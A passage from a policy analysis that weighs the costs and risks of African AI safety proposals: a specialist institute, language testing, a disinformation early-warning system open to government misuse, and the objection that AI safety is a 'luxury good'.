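The institute is affordable on a small scale. Twenty specialists paid at the AU digital fellowship's rate of about €31,300 a year would cost €626,000 a year, or roughly €11,400 for each AU member. That rate may be too low to keep good engineers, and the total excludes computing costs. The language tests are also feasible. If each of 25 languages needed 1,000 test questions and a speaker spent ten minutes on each question, the work would take about 4,200 hours, or two and a half person-years.

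The early warning system needs more caution. It would scan social media, messaging and radio for inflammatory stories, and a government could use the same system to find its opponents. Kenya's conduct in 2024 makes this a realistic worry. The proposal counts journalists and community groups among the system's users, and they could run it with less danger if they controlled the data.

Some people reject the whole AI safety agenda as a rich country's priority. Iluobe and Selvan describe the view that safety is a "luxury good", which governments can afford only after they have met basic needs. They quote the Nigerian investor Tony Elumelu, who said that Africa "should not even talk about AI" while many people lack electricity. They first answer that disinformation, misuse of surveillance and job losses are already present. This supports spending on everyday risks, but not on risks from frontier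 models.

They also argue that the choice between safety and development is partly a product of politics, since technology companies influence which problems governments treat as urgent. Their most useful point is that a government's choices of infrastructure, suppliers and standards lock it in, because changing them later is expensive. This is a good reason to put inspection rights in a data centre's licence now, but a weaker reason to send officials to every international summit.

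Several governments have already decided to spend on AI, so it is fairer to compare the cost of AI safety with the rest of that spending. Elumelu's objection would be decisive if the money for safety came out of the budget for power lines. Ghana plans a $250 million computing centre. One percent of that would pay several dozen specialists for a year at the AU fellowship's rate, and some of them could test the systems the centre is meant to run.
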